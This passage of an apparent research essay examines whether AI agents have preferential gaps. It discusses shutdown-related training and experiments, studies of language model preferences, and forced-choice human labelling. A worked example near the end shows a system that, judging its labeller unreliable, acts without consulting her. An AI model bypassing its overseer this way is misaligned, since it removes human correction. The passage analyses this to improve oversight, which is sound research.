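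No one appears to have published the full sweetening test for an AI agent. The language model experiments come close. The same model faced 500 prompts with varied tasks and scores, and its average neutrality of 0.998 means that it split its choices almost evenly on nearly all of them. A model that valued scores on one scale for both lengths could hardly have been indifferent every time. But the prompts didn't hold a task fixed while improving one result. The training reward also scores the best result at each length as 1, so the model might have learned to treat the best available result at each length as equally good. It would then be indifferent between options defined by their alternatives, like Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

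### Measuring the preferences models already have

Studies of language models not trained to satisfy POST mostly look for a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and found that the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. They admit that greater decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the resulting preferences are coherent.

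Some answers depended on the order of the options. When the models lacked a firm preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Critics took this as a sign of weak preferences. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that always giving the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it must choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which improved their utility models' predictions of other choices.

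The reply is persuasive evidence that the models had no preference on those pairs. It doesn't show that they were indifferent, because a model with a preferential gap could also answer "A" every time.

Nor does a good fit to a utility model rule out gaps. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and predict that a model will choose x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

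where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thornley's ice cream customer, who can't rank pistachio against either kind of mint, fits this formula well. Give plain mint an average of 0, mint with chocolate chips 1 and pistachio 0.5, and let the spread be 0.2 for both mints and 5 for pistachio. The formula then predicts that the customer chooses mint with chips over plain mint more than 99% of the time, but pistachio over plain mint only 54% of the time and over mint with chips 46% of the time. The gap has turned into a large spread for pistachio.

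Detecting a gap therefore takes a pattern of forced choices rather than a single one. A researcher could run sweetening tests on outcomes with an unusually large spread. This would still miss a gap that the model always settles the same way, as the assistant does when its designers set k to 1.

More recent work complicates the idea that a model has a single preference ranking, but it doesn't test for gaps. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that the preferences it measured consistently in forced choices did not act as incentives for the models' behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used four wordings of every question and both orders of the options, but still forced a choice each time. It predicted preferences better by using several rankings at once, which resemble the set of utility functions that represents an agent with gaps.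 However, a model that switches between complete rankings from prompt to prompt might have no gap on any single occasion.

Other methods could be adapted. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then find the costs that best explain the decision. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues' side-by-side questions, this method separates beliefs from values, but it still fits a single set of costs. The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) offer a model points for choosing a number and attach a period of shutdown to the highest number. The period can range from none to the longest imaginable while the points stay fixed, so the design could also be used for souring tests.

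*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that letting models answer "can't decide" may not be enough to reveal gaps in their preferences. It gave models a description of someone's preferences and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the description didn't settle the matter, two models almost never answered "can't decide", although they answered every matching question correctly when the description did settle it. Rewriting the description in ordinary language made no difference. The questions weren't about the models' own preferences, but a model that can't recognise a gap in a description it has just read may not reliably report gaps in its own preferences either.

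### People who have to choose

Forced choices are also used to train models. Companies commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the results to train a reward model that scores new answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will appear irrational to a system that learns from her choices. She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow, and the system will treat the reversal as an error.

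Suppose a labeller is shown a brief answer, a detailed answer, and the same detailed answer with a small improvement. She prefers the improved version to the original, but she can't rank either against the brief answer. She has to choose between the answers in each pair 100 times. She picks the improved version over the original every time, and splits her choices evenly on the other two pairs.

A strict ranking contradicts 50 of her choices on each of those two pairs, wherever the learner places the brief answer, so at least 100 of her 300 choices look like errors. Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem, because the brief answer can't tie with both detailed answers when one of those is better than the other.

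This matters for oversight because a system has less reason to defer to someone it considers unreliable. Suppose it has a plan that she would like with probability 0.7 and dislike with probability 0.3, worth 1 and −1 respectively. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Asking her is worth 0.7 if she always judges correctly, since she would block a bad plan. But if the system expects her to be wrong a third of the time, asking is worth only

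0.7 × 2/3 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.37,

so it goes ahead without her. Yet all her apparent errors came from comparisons she couldn't make, and she might have judged this plan perfectly.

If she could answer "cannot compare", the data would contain 100 consistent choices and 200 abstentions. The system would have no evidence that she was unreliable, and asking her would again be worth 0.7. It would also learn not to offer the original detailed answer when the improved one was available, and to let her choose between brief and detailed. A reward model that gives each answer a single score couldn't represent this information, so its designers would need a set of scores or a partial ranking.

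The extra answer gives the system fewer rankings to learn from, and a tired labeller may use it to avoid thinking. The form should also offer "equally good" as a separate answer, since the system learns different things from indifference and from a gap. The designers can check whether labellers are confusing the two by slightly improving one option and asking again.
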